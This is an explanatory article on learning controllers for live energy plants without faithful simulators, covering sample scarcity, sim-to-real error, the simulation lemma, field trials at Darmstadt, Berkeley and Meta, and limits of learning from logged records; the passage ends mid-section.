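# Learning controllers on live infrastructure without a faithful simulator

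## What does it mean to learn on a live plant without a simulator?

A learning controller gets its rule for acting from data, and the rule may change as more data arrive. Many use reinforcement learning (RL), in which software observes the results of actions to learn which ones earn the most reward over time. Engineers have tried RL on the cooling of buildings and data centres, factory heating networks and chemical processes, usually to save energy or money.

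Reinforcement learning's best-known results come from games and other simulated worlds, where attempts are practically unlimited and a bad move does no harm. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observed that for real systems "there is rarely a good simulator", and that these systems often change over time and are slow or expensive to run. They named data-centre cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly. A live plant is equipment in service that people or production depend on. Without a simulator, a controller can learn only from the plant itself and from records made while an earlier controller ran it.

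### A chiller plant and its layers of control

A chiller plant makes cold water for one or more large buildings. Sunlight, outdoor air, people, lights and computers all add heat to those buildings, and engineers call the total the load. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a plant removes it. Pumps send cold water to coils, and fans blow the building's warm air across them. This cools and dries the air and warms the water. A chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, takes the heat out of the returning water and passes it to a second loop of water, called the condenser water. Other pumps carry the condenser water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation releases the heat to the open air. A big plant has several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that it can keep running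 if one fails.

Running the tower fans harder returns colder condenser water to the chillers, which then need less electricity, but past some point the fans use more extra electricity than the chillers save. That point depends on the load, the weather and the number of machines running. The best number of machines to run also varies. In plant records from similar outdoor conditions, Luo and colleagues found that two chillers used more electricity than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of heat), but less at 800 tons.

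Such a plant has several layers of control. The valves, motors and sensors form the bottom layer. Local feedback loops form the next, and each one measures a quantity and adjusts a device to hold that quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. Most of these loops use PID control, a formula that corrects according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) attributes PID's dominance to its simplicity, robustness and low cost. A chiller also comes with its own controller. The factory setpoint for the water leaving one family of Daikin water-cooled chillers is 7 °C, according to Daikin's *Control Panel Operating Manual*. By default, the controller starts another compressor when the running ones are loaded and the water is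 still more than 1 °C above the setpoint.

Supervisory control means choosing setpoints, such as the 7 °C, and deciding which machines run, including how many chillers. Lower-level controllers then move the valves and motors. On most chiller plants, supervisory control is handled by a rule-based controller, which follows fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience and basic physics. The rules are dependable and easy to read, but they are coarse because nobody can work out by hand the best combination of a dozen settings for every load and weather condition.

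The Daikin controller runs its safety checks whatever setpoint the supervisory layer has requested. It stops every refrigerant circuit at once if water in the evaporator, the part of the chiller that cools the building's water, falls below the freeze limit or stops flowing. If the condenser pressure climbs too high, it stops the affected circuit. Most of these trips stay in force until someone resets them. The checks are not fully separate from the supervisory layer, because a building management system can clear the freeze alarm over the network, though only after the water has warmed up again.

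Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways a learning controller could attach to this stack: it can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work in combination with a planning controller, or generate setpoints and schedules from the supervisory layer. Work on live plants with several large machines tends to use the last. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a research factory in Darmstadt where an RL policy's commands overwrite those of the rule-based controller, while the local controls still sequence pumps and valves. If the temperature in a storage tank leaves its permitted range, the rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back within it. Returning control to the rule-based controller in this way, automatically or manually, is called a fallback.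 The learning controller also worked from the supervisory layer in the two cooling trials that Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane ran. There, the building management system could alter an action before it reached the equipment, which is a simple form of safety filter.

Working at the supervisory level gives a learner some protection. A poor setpoint usually does its harm over minutes or hours, which leaves time to notice, and the control layers underneath still block the worst commands. The disadvantage is that the learner never acts on the machinery directly, so it observes the combined response of the plant and all the local controllers in between, whose logic the manufacturers often do not disclose.

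### The learning problem

Luo and colleagues translated their plants into the standard vocabulary of RL. Each step lasts five minutes.

| Term | Meaning | On the chiller plant |
|---|---|---|
| State | The current sensor readings | 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on |
| Action | What the controller chooses at each step | 12 settings, such as each chiller's water temperature (40–52 °F, or about 4–11 °C) and the number of towers and pumps running |
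| Reward | A number that scores each step | Minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes |
| Policy | The rule that turns the current readings into an action | For example: at this load and humidity, run one chiller and two towers |
| Value function | The total reward to expect from a state, or from an action in that state, under a given policy | The energy the plant will use from now on if the condenser water setpoint drops by two degrees |
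| Constraint | A limit that an action or a sensor reading must respect | For example: supply water no warmer than 45 °F (about 7 °C) |

Reward and value differ because actions have lasting effects. Starting a second chiller changed the plant's energy use for that five-minute interval, but it also limited later actions, because a rule prevented chillers from going on and off more than once in two hours. A controller that chose actions by the next reward alone would ignore those later effects.

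In slightly simplified notation, the controller's task is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{and} \quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{t+T_c}) \le u .$$

Here *r* is the reward, *a* the action and *s* the state at step *t*, and *T* is how far ahead the controller counts rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over everything uncertain, including the weather. The first condition keeps each setting between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*. The second requires some function *c* of the readings over the next *T<sub>c</sub>* steps, such as the highest water temperature, to stay under a ceiling *u*.

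The limits are necessary because, if energy use were the only score, the best policy would be to switch the plant off. A controller can always obey limits on its own actions by discarding any option outside the allowed range, but it has to predict whether future readings will stay within their limits, and a heat wave or a crowd can make that prediction wrong.

Many formulations therefore state the second kind as a probability. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, require the state to stay in its permitted region with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, where δ is the tolerated risk. A plant with an acceptable average temperature can still overheat every afternoon, and they warn that keeping a limit only on average, a common shortcut in RL, is insufficient for most engineering systems.

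This objective doesn't require trial and error. Engineers who have a good mathematical model of the plant can use model predictive control (MPC), the main model-based alternative to RL. An MPC controller uses the model to plan a sequence of actions over the coming hours, takes the first step, reads the sensors and plans again. It handles limits by including them as conditions in the plan. The drawback is that somebody must build, check and maintain a model for each plant, and Luo and colleagues chose RL partly to avoid that work. The two approaches overlap, as Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. Some MPC controllers fit their models to data and update them during operation, and some RL controllers learn a model and plan with it.

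### Where experience can come from

An RL controller needs examples of states, actions and their outcomes, which can come from a simulator, logged data or the live plant.

A simulator produces examples quickly and without risk. Engineers can restart it at any moment, run it faster than real time, or run hundreds of copies at once. But simulators are laborious to build. According to *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an expert may need months to build an accurate model of one building in EnergyPlus, the program most often used, and cannot do so without knowing the building's layout and thermal properties. The effort is worthwhile only if the simulator is faithful, meaning accurate enough that a policy that does well in it does about as well on the live plant. The difference in the policy's performance between the simulator and the plant is called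 the sim-to-real gap.

Logged data are records of sensor readings and actions from when an earlier controller ran the plant. Most large buildings already store them, though cleaning them takes work. Learning from them alone, with no new experiments during training, is called offline RL. Its weakness is that the logs don't show the effects of actions the old controller never took. Luo and colleagues had somewhat less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, whose fixed rules kept many settings at the same value throughout. Such records contain plenty of information about weather and load, but almost none about the effects of changing those settings. They also contain few emergencies, so a controller trained on them has little data about the conditions it most needs to avoid.

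A controller that learns on the live plant has no sim-to-real gap, because every reading reflects the actual pipes, heat-exchanger fouling and tenants. But it can collect examples only as fast as the plant runs, and each one uses energy, makes tenants less comfortable or adds wear to the equipment.

### Fixed policies and policies that keep learning

A controller's training may end before it goes into service or continue afterward. The Darmstadt policy learned in a simulator and then ran the factory's heating network without further training. Luo and colleagues instead retrained their controller every day on all the data up to that day, so its policy was fixed within each day but could change the next. The general pattern, described by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, is to train a first policy on the old controller's logs, run the plant with it, train a second policy on the new data, and so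 on.

A fixed policy is easier to vouch for because engineers have tested the same policy that runs on the plant. But plants change. Mineral scale and dirt reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and a cleaning restores it in a day. Temperature sensors drift, and recalibration makes their readings jump. A policy that keeps learning can adapt to these changes, but each update replaces the tested policy with a new one, and bad sensor data can make the new one worse. Any approval then has to cover the updating procedure as well as the current policy.

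### Two hundred and eighty-eight samples a day

At one example every five minutes, a chiller plant yields at most 288 examples a day, 8,640 in a 30-day month and about 105,000 in a year. There is only one plant, and nobody can speed it up or reset it to an earlier state to see what another choice would have done.

By contrast, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) follows ordinary practice in RL research. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues ran each of two leading algorithms for 30,000 episodes on simulated tasks such as making a four-legged figure walk. If each episode were a day at the chiller plant, 30,000 would take 82 years.

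The number of possible actions makes the shortage worse. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, Luo and colleagues counted about ten million combinations of their 12 settings. Trying each once, at 288 a day, would take some 95 years. Their limits on actions cut the number to roughly 100,000, but trying each of those once would still take most of a year, and each would be tried only in that day's weather. A controller can learn without trying every combination, because a neural network can estimate the effect of one setting from nearby ones. But the network needs variation to learn from, and the 288 daily samples provide less of it than 288 independent samples would. Consecutive readings are similar, a whole day may bring one kind of weather, and the two-hour rule allows only about a dozen on-off cycles of a chiller. Meanwhile, the facility managers expected the new controller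 to match the old rules within a few weeks.

*Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learned to control simulated buildings from five weeks of data, which is an estimate of what a real building would need. The paper reports that RL without a model needs years or decades of data from a building, and that earlier methods with a learned model needed 6 to 12 months. After each stretch of operation, the method fits a small model to the data so far and trains the controller in that model. The model predicts only the indoor temperature and the reward, which the controller can influence, while the method replays weather and prices as recorded. Training also runs in strict date order, because earlier studies had let the controller train on an April episode and then a February one, which is impossible in a real building.

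### Every trial is real

Suppose a plant has always supplied water at 7 °C, and 9 °C would save electricity. The plant has no data at 9 °C, so the controller has to try it to find out. Trying an action to learn what it does, even though the controller doesn't believe it is the best one, is called exploration. Occupants may not notice the trial on a cool, dry day, but on a humid day the warmer coils may remove too little moisture from the air to keep them comfortable. Trying colder water instead brings the chiller closer to its freeze limit. If the chiller trips, it shuts down to prevent damage, and the building can't use it until someone clears the alarm.

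Specialists disagree about whether a controller should start learning on a live plant. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) calls training directly on a real building "inefficient, dangerous and impractical", and offers a simulator instead. *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues for starting on the real building with no prior training, and cites a precedent in which the controller had three hours to collect data first. At the chiller plant's pace, three hours would yield 36 samples, all from one part of one day. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, tells operators of critical infrastructure to put an AI system into production only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Operators without a faithful simulator or a spare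 plant have nowhere else to do that testing.

Caution limits what the controller can learn. The first policy has to perform tolerably before the owners will let it control the equipment, and it has to keep performing while it learns, so it stays close to what the old controller did. As Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, the resulting data vary little and cover only a small part of what the plant could do, and the controller needs more varied data to find anything better than the old rules.

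## Why are faithful simulators rare, and what happens when a controller is trained on an imperfect one?

Few simulators of real plants are faithful. Most buildings and factories differ from one another, so engineers have to model each one separately, and the plant keeps changing after they finish.

### What a model costs

The most detailed account of the labour comes from an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where researchers installed an MPC controller for about 6,000 square metres. In *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated that the job took 239 person-days: 79 for developing and integrating the models, 70 for preparation (including collecting data and installing sensors), 60 for deployment and 30 for the controller software. Most of the team had never done such an installation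 before, and repeat work took less time. In *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026) put two later rounds of changes to the same controller at 88 and 27 person-days.

Comparable figures are scarce. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that only 13 of 104 papers on field trials gave information on costs or related difficulties. One team needed 190 engineer-days for a single house and would have to repeat 40 of them at every new house.

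The 79 days at Berkeley produced a fairly simple model. It divides the offices into four zones and describes each with two heat capacities and two thermal resistances, whose values come from one to three weeks of operating data. An MPC controller can use such a model because it replans every ten minutes from new measurements. But a simulator for training an RL controller must stay accurate over days of simulated operation and under any action the learner might try, including actions the plant has never taken.

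### Missing information and changing plants

Some of the information that a faithful simulator needs is unavailable. For instance, a simulated chiller has to reproduce the logic of the real chiller's controller, which is often undisclosed. Sensor data is also limited. Each storage tank in the Darmstadt factory has three temperature sensors, at the bottom, middle and top. The water forms layers, with hot above cold, so three readings give only a rough idea of how much heat the tank holds. According to Lademann and colleagues, most industrial sites have fewer sensors than this factory.

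The sensors can also be wrong. On the roof at Berkeley, the outdoor temperature sensors on different air-handling units disagreed by up to about 4 °C. Compared with the campus weather station, they read up to 4 °C too low at night and about 5 °C too high by day, probably because of sunlight and nearby roof surfaces. A model fitted to such readings inherits their errors. Blum and colleagues calculated that, in one operating condition, an error of 1 °C in the temperature of the air entering a cooling coil would shift the estimated cooling by 9% of the unit's capacity, and an error of 3 °C would shift it by 26%.

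Records made under fixed rules vary little, so some teams run step tests, in which they change a setting abruptly and record the response. In an occupied building they may have to test at weekends, and a weekend can be too short if the building has concrete floors that store heat and respond slowly.

A finished model then becomes inaccurate as the building and its operation change. New air filters at Berkeley changed the relation between fan power and air flow. The facility managers rewrote the building's schedules between the first and second trials. Before the tests in spring 2025, three compressors failed, which left one rooftop unit with no mechanical cooling and another with half. In an earlier trial, operators closed the outside-air dampers because of a nearby wildfire, an event few engineers would think to simulate. The MPC controller malfunctioned because its model still included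 outdoor air.

Adding detail also makes a simulator slower. Detailed plant models combine slow heating and cooling with machines that switch on and off suddenly, and the resulting equations take a long time to solve. RL needs many simulated days, so an accurate model can still be too slow for training. Lademann and colleagues had the controller act every three minutes, partly to keep the simulation fast, and did not analyse whether that was often enough.

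### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulator overestimates the change in a room's temperature by 0.05 °C at every five-minute step. If nothing corrects the bias, the simulated room is 0.6 °C too warm after an hour and 14.4 °C too warm after a day. Heat losses usually limit this drift, because a simulated room that is too warm also loses heat faster. Let *e* be the error, *b* the bias that each step adds, and ρ the fraction of the existing error that survives to the next step. Then

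$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + b, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad \frac{b}{1-\rho}.$$

With *b* = 0.05 °C and ρ = 0.98, the error settles at 2.5 °C. During working hours, the Berkeley offices have heating and cooling setpoints of 21 °C and 23 °C, so an error that large could make a room that needs heating appear to need cooling.

MPC limits this accumulation by starting each plan from the measured temperature. Simulator-based RL has no comparable correction during training. The training runs for the Darmstadt policy lasted seven simulated days, or 3,360 steps, with no measurements to correct the simulation. In service, the policy reads real sensors, but it learned how to respond to them from a simulator that got the effects of its actions wrong.

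### How training favours errors

Model errors can also do harm because training selects policies with high scores, and some scores are high because of such errors. Suppose engineers test 100 equally good policies, and each policy's simulator score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The highest of these errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the top-scoring policy appears about 5% better than it is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The overstatement grows with the number of options, from about 0.85 standard deviations for three to about two for 30, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

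In that example all the policies were equally good, so the error only disappoints the plant's owner. When policies differ, the error can change which one is chosen. If one policy truly saves 10% and 100 others save 8%, the highest simulated saving among the 100 will average about 13%, and the better policy will rank below it about nine times in ten.

Errors in a real simulator are less random than this. Similar policies share the same error, so there are fewer independent chances for a policy to score well by luck. But an RL algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the score, rather than picking from a fixed list. If the simulator understates the power that cooling-tower fans use at high speed, training will push the fans toward high speed.

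Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for robots. They assumed that the real system's parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, come from some probability distribution, and that engineers train on *n* simulators with parameters drawn from it. If *J*(θ, ξ) is the score of policy θ in a system with parameters ξ, then

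$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)\right]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

The first term is the winner's average score on the simulators that produced it, and the second is the best average score any policy could achieve over the whole distribution. So the winner's score is too high on average, even when the simulators are right on average. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy which exploits modelling errors can damage a real robot.

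### The simulation lemma

A result known as the simulation lemma limits how much a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it with exact constants. Scale the reward so that it lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε<sub>R</sub> be the largest error in the model's average reward in any state, and let ε<sub>T</sub> measure the error in its predictions of the next state. To find ε<sub>T</sub>, add up the differences between the real and modelled probabilities over all possible next states, and take the largest total for any starting state and policy. Half of ε<sub>T</sub> is then the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. If *V* is a policy's value on the real system and *V̂* its value in the model,

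$$\big|V-\hat V\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The number of future steps that affect the controller's decisions is roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours at five minutes per step. The effect of an error in the reward grows in proportion to this horizon, but the effect of an error in the next state grows with its square, because a wrong state leads to more wrong states. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time before returning to real data.

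The older bound becomes useless for long horizons, since it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr derived a tighter one:

$$\big|V-\hat V\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

With γ = 0.99 again, the highest possible value is 100. If the model's rewards are exact but it misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, the old bound is 9.9 and the new one is 9.0. If it misplaces 1%, the bounds are 99 and about 50.

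These figures are for one policy evaluated in both systems. An engineer who trains in the model and installs the policy that performs best there can lose up to twice as much, because the model's estimate may be too high for that policy and too low for the one that is best in the real system. At 1% misplaced probability, there is practically no guarantee left.

Lobel and Parr show by example that no smaller bound can hold in general. In a plant version of their example, the simulated plant runs forever at full reward, while the real one has a 1% chance of permanent shutdown at each step. The plant's value is 100 in the simulator but about 50 in reality. Most model errors do far less harm, but a simulator that omits a rare failure can be badly wrong even if it matches the plant on almost every day.

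The lemma also fits temperatures poorly. If a simulator predicts 20.05 °C and the real temperature is 20.00 °C, the simulator assigns all its probability to the wrong state, although the difference hardly matters. Lobel and Parr mention related work on systems that respond smoothly, which measures the distance between states instead. An engineer who knows that a model's energy totals are 5% off cannot turn that figure into a useful guarantee about a new policy, and has to try the policy on the plant.

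### The heating network in Darmstadt

Lademann and colleagues report such a trial at the Technical University of Darmstadt's ETA Research Factory. The factory's high-temperature heating network has a gas boiler and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity. The factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid, so the best time to run the units depends on prices that vary through the day. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank. It cannot directly operate a second tank, the buffer, which sits between the heat sources and the consumers. The target temperature is 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when the network only heats the building.

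The engineers modelled the network, including its machines and local control logic, in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. They then calibrated the model by adjusting its parameters until its output matched measurements. Over a two-day check, the model's total electricity was off by 6% and its total gas by 5%.

The engineers trained the policy in this simulator. Every three minutes, it chose one of three options for each of four devices. The options were off or one of two temperature setpoints for the boiler and the two heat and power units, and discharge, idle or charge for the storage tank. Limiting the policy to these 81 combinations made operation steadier but may have excluded better settings. The engineers also used action masking, in which software removes forbidden options before the policy chooses, to keep each heat and power unit running for at least three hours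 after it started. The reward combined the costs of gas, electricity and maintenance with penalties for problems such as poor temperatures and frequent starts.

On the real network, the fallback took over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank rose above 85 °C or fell below 45 °C (40 °C when the factory was not producing). The results cover the whole trial, including any time under the fallback.

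| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: RL | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network, 3 days: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
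| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target than the rule-based controller did. On the real network it cost about 4% more, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. Its only remaining advantage was about 1% lower emissions.

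The trial lasted only three days, and the two controllers began from different states. The engineers could reproduce the heat demand, the electricity use of other processes and the factory's operating mode, but not the tank temperatures. A controller that starts with a hot tank can deliver heat without buying gas for it, and dividing the cost by the energy delivered doesn't fully remove that advantage. The different starting temperatures could easily account for a cost difference of 0.3 cents. The temperature result is harder to explain this way, because if the shortfall is a plain average over the three days, a cold start alone would have had to keep the water an extra 20 K below target for almost nine hours.

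The simulated and real columns also cover different periods, so a difference between them may not come from the model. As a rough check, the rule-based controller's reward fell from about −20 a day in simulation to −32 a day on the real network, while the RL policy's fell from −15 to −99. Different days and starting temperatures may explain some of the RL policy's drop, but the rule-based controller's reward fell much less. Simulating the same three days from the measured starting temperatures would separate the effects better.

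The error may lie in how the simulator modelled the storage tank. Both in simulation and on the real network, the policy used the tank constantly, switched often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit, so it depended heavily on the part of the plant whose state was hardest to measure. A model can match total gas and electricity over two days and still misrepresent how heat moves through the tank, because errors at different times cancel in the totals. Lademann and colleagues also blame the setup of the learning problem for the policy's failure to exploit changing electricity prices. The policy received no forecasts, and its reward and discount factor may have given too little weight to later savings. But these faults were also present in simulation, where the policy still beat the rules.

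The data release, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, also contains runs of MPC and of a controller in which devices bid against each other in a small market. Other researchers can use it to compare the methods on the same network.

### Calibrating the model, and keeping it calibrated

Calibration is the usual first remedy, and at Darmstadt it improved the model without making it faithful. Lademann, Clement and colleagues, in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, found the simulated electricity 13.3% too low and the gas 11.6% too low in an earlier 24-hour check under the rule-based controller, even after fitting selected parameters. The later errors of 6% and 5% are about half as large, although the two checks differed in length. But several parameters in the later calibration ended at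 the edge of their permitted range, which usually means the fit is compensating for a fault elsewhere. Lademann and colleagues suspected the model's structure or the measurements.

The Berkeley trials are better evidence for frequent recalibration. Software there re-estimated the building and fan parameters from recent data each day, which let the model adjust to the new air filters. In the first trial, the researchers alternated between MPC and the old controls, usually week by week, and estimated that MPC used about 40% less energy for heating, cooling and ventilation over 31 days. The MPC model had only four zones, so a simple model can be good enough if it is corrected often with measurements.

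Recalibration didn't correct for broken equipment. The software re-estimated only some of the parameters, not the limits on cooling power, so when the compressors were out of service in March 2025, the controller kept requesting full output from them. The researchers then lowered the limits by hand, and the next night the controller drew in cold outdoor air to prepare for another warm day. This overcooled some rooms but reduced midday discomfort. After the wildfire, Zanetti and colleagues added a mode that sets the available outdoor air to zero.

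An MPC controller uses a corrected model the next time it plans, but engineers have to retrain a fixed policy. Lademann and colleagues warn that retraining generally includes a new search for suitable training settings.

### Training on many simulators

When engineers don't know the right parameters, they can also train the controller on many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. For each simulated run, the software draws values from a range for uncertain quantities, such as friction or time delays in a robot, or pump efficiency and fouling in a chiller plant. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average score over all the versions. A policy that exploits a mistake in one version tends to do badly in others.

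Muratore and colleagues tested the idea on two laboratory rigs, which balanced a ball on a plate and a pendulum on a moving cart. Their algorithm estimated how much better another policy could do on a sample of simulators, and stopped training once the estimated improvement was small. The resulting policies worked on the hardware with no further training.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives conditions under which domain randomization should work. If the family of simulators is finite, or varies smoothly with its parameters, the policy's average loss per step, relative to the best policy for the real system, shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. This result is little help when the real plant has a fault, such as a stuck damper, that none of the simulators resembles.

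Training controllers in randomised simulators has worked well but unevenly in robotics. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), it has produced controllers that let a robot hand turn objects and manipulate a Rubik's Cube. For four-legged robots, randomising the physics wasn't enough. Engineers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomised only what they still didn't know. The survey also notes that randomisation produces cautious policies, which are useful when the real system is unfamiliar and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise perform worse than they could.

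Plant owners might accept that trade, but their fixed rules are already a cautious controller, so a learned policy has to save enough to justify replacing them. No tenants or production lines depended on the rigs and robots, so their success is weak evidence of how much performance a heating network would lose.

### Correcting the policy on site

Data from the real system can narrow the range of simulators used for training. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) describes a method for robots that starts with broad ranges for the simulator's parameters, trains a policy, and runs it on the real robot. The method then shifts the ranges so that simulated behaviour looks more like the recorded behaviour, and repeats the cycle. Each cycle needs only a few real runs because most of the practice happens in simulation.

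Engineers can also fine-tune the policy itself by continuing to train it on data from the plant. Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025), in *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, propose such a method for electricity networks, where simulators often ignore battery losses and sensor errors. The method needs no prior knowledge of the physical system and includes a classifier that trains during operation.

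Evidence from working energy plants is thin. Lademann and colleagues consider further learning on the Darmstadt network feasible, but only with safe exploration and methods that need little data. A policy trained in a simulator that has to keep learning on the plant has the same shortage of samples as one trained there from the start, though it should start from a better position. Some teams train without a simulator. *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026) describes a prolonged trial in several occupied buildings on district heating, with no detailed model.

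An easier check is to run the controller without letting it act. Before the Berkeley trial, the MPC controller ran for long periods on live data while the building management system recorded the controller's setpoints without applying them. This let the researchers find crashes, missing data and unstable commands, but it couldn't show how the building would have responded.

### Meta's data centres

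Meta judged simulator training good enough for its data centres, which mostly cool their servers with outdoor air. Fans push the air through filters and a misting chamber, then down into the server rooms. Conventional controls keep the supply air between 18 °C and 30 °C and its relative humidity between 13% and 80%. In a pilot that began in 2021, an RL policy chose the airflow setpoint, which determines how hard the fans work and how much air needs cooling or humidifying.

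Meta trained its policy in a simulator because, during trial and error on the live site, a bad action could breach service requirements or overheat the servers. Its engineers built the physics-based simulator from the buildings' geometry, materials, equipment and control strategies. Training starts from a recorded past state. The software tries different airflows, and the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each. The software then uses the actions with the best rewards to update the policy. The simulator can also supply weather and server loads missing from the records, and lets Meta train a policy for a new building that has no records yet.

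Over the next couple of years, the policy reduced supply-fan energy by an average of 20% and water use by 4% in the pilot region. Temperatures stayed within their limits in the operating data Meta published. Meta compared the new airflow with the original controls' setpoint but gave no figures for how closely the savings matched the simulator's predictions, so the size of the sim-to-real gap is unknown.

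Several features made this an easier problem than the Darmstadt network. The policy chose one setpoint and left temperature and humidity to the existing controls. Meta also knew its buildings in unusual detail. Most of the air passes through once and leaves, so the effects of a wrong airflow should appear in the server room fairly soon, whereas a storage tank can prolong the effects of a bad decision for hours. Because each simulated trial starts from a recorded state, model errors have less time to accumulate. Selecting the actions with the best simulated rewards can still favour actions that look good because of the simulator's mistakes, but a 20% saving in fan energy allows for some such errors. By 2024 Meta was extending the controller to its other existing data centres and planned to use the same method when designing new ones for AI.

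## Can a controller learn from a plant's past records alone?

A controller can learn from past records how the plant behaved under its old rules, and sometimes how to improve on those rules a little, but it can't learn the effect of an action that was never tried under them, however many years the records cover.

### Two plants with identical records

Suppose two chiller plants always run two condenser-water pumps when the load is 500 tons, and each plant draws 300 kW at that load. At plant A, a third pump would save 10 kW, because three pumps running slowly can move the same amount of water with less electricity than two running fast. At plant B, the pumps have only one speed, and a third would add 10 kW.

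| | Two pumps (always recorded) | Three pumps (never tried) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 300 kW | 290 kW |
| Plant B | 300 kW | 310 kW |

The two plants' records are the same, so any algorithm that uses only the records must produce the same policy for both. Running three pumps loses 10 kW at B, and running two loses 10 kW at A. If the policy runs three pumps with probability *p*, its average loss is 10(1 − *p*) kW at A and 10*p* kW at B, so it loses at least 5 kW at one of the plants. Ten more years of the same records would not change that figure. Statisticians call this an identification problem. An engineer could solve it by reading the pumps' data sheets or running the third pump for an afternoon, but both add information from outside the records.

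Most rules vary the number of pumps with the load. If the rules start a third pump at 600 tons, the records include three-pump operation, but only at high loads, which mixes the pump's effect with the load's. The fairest comparison is between hours just below and just above 600 tons, when conditions were nearly the same but the number of pumps differed. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops this idea into a general method for records from fixed rules. Here, the method estimates the third pump's effect near 600 tons. To apply that estimate at 500 tons, an engineer has to assume that the effect changes little between the two loads.

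Feedback can cause the same ambiguity even when the action changes constantly. Let *x* be a room's temperature above its setpoint and *u* the extra opening of a cooling valve. Suppose that the room follows the first equation below, apart from random disturbances, and that the old controller follows the second:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = k\,x_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t .$$

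The records determine only the combination *a* − *bk*. If *k* = 0.5 and the combination equals 0.7, the valve could be cooling the room (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4), doing nothing (*a* = 0.7, *b* = 0) or heating it (*a* = 0.5, *b* = −0.4). A model in the Google and Trane trials had a fault similar to that of the second case, where the valve has no effect.

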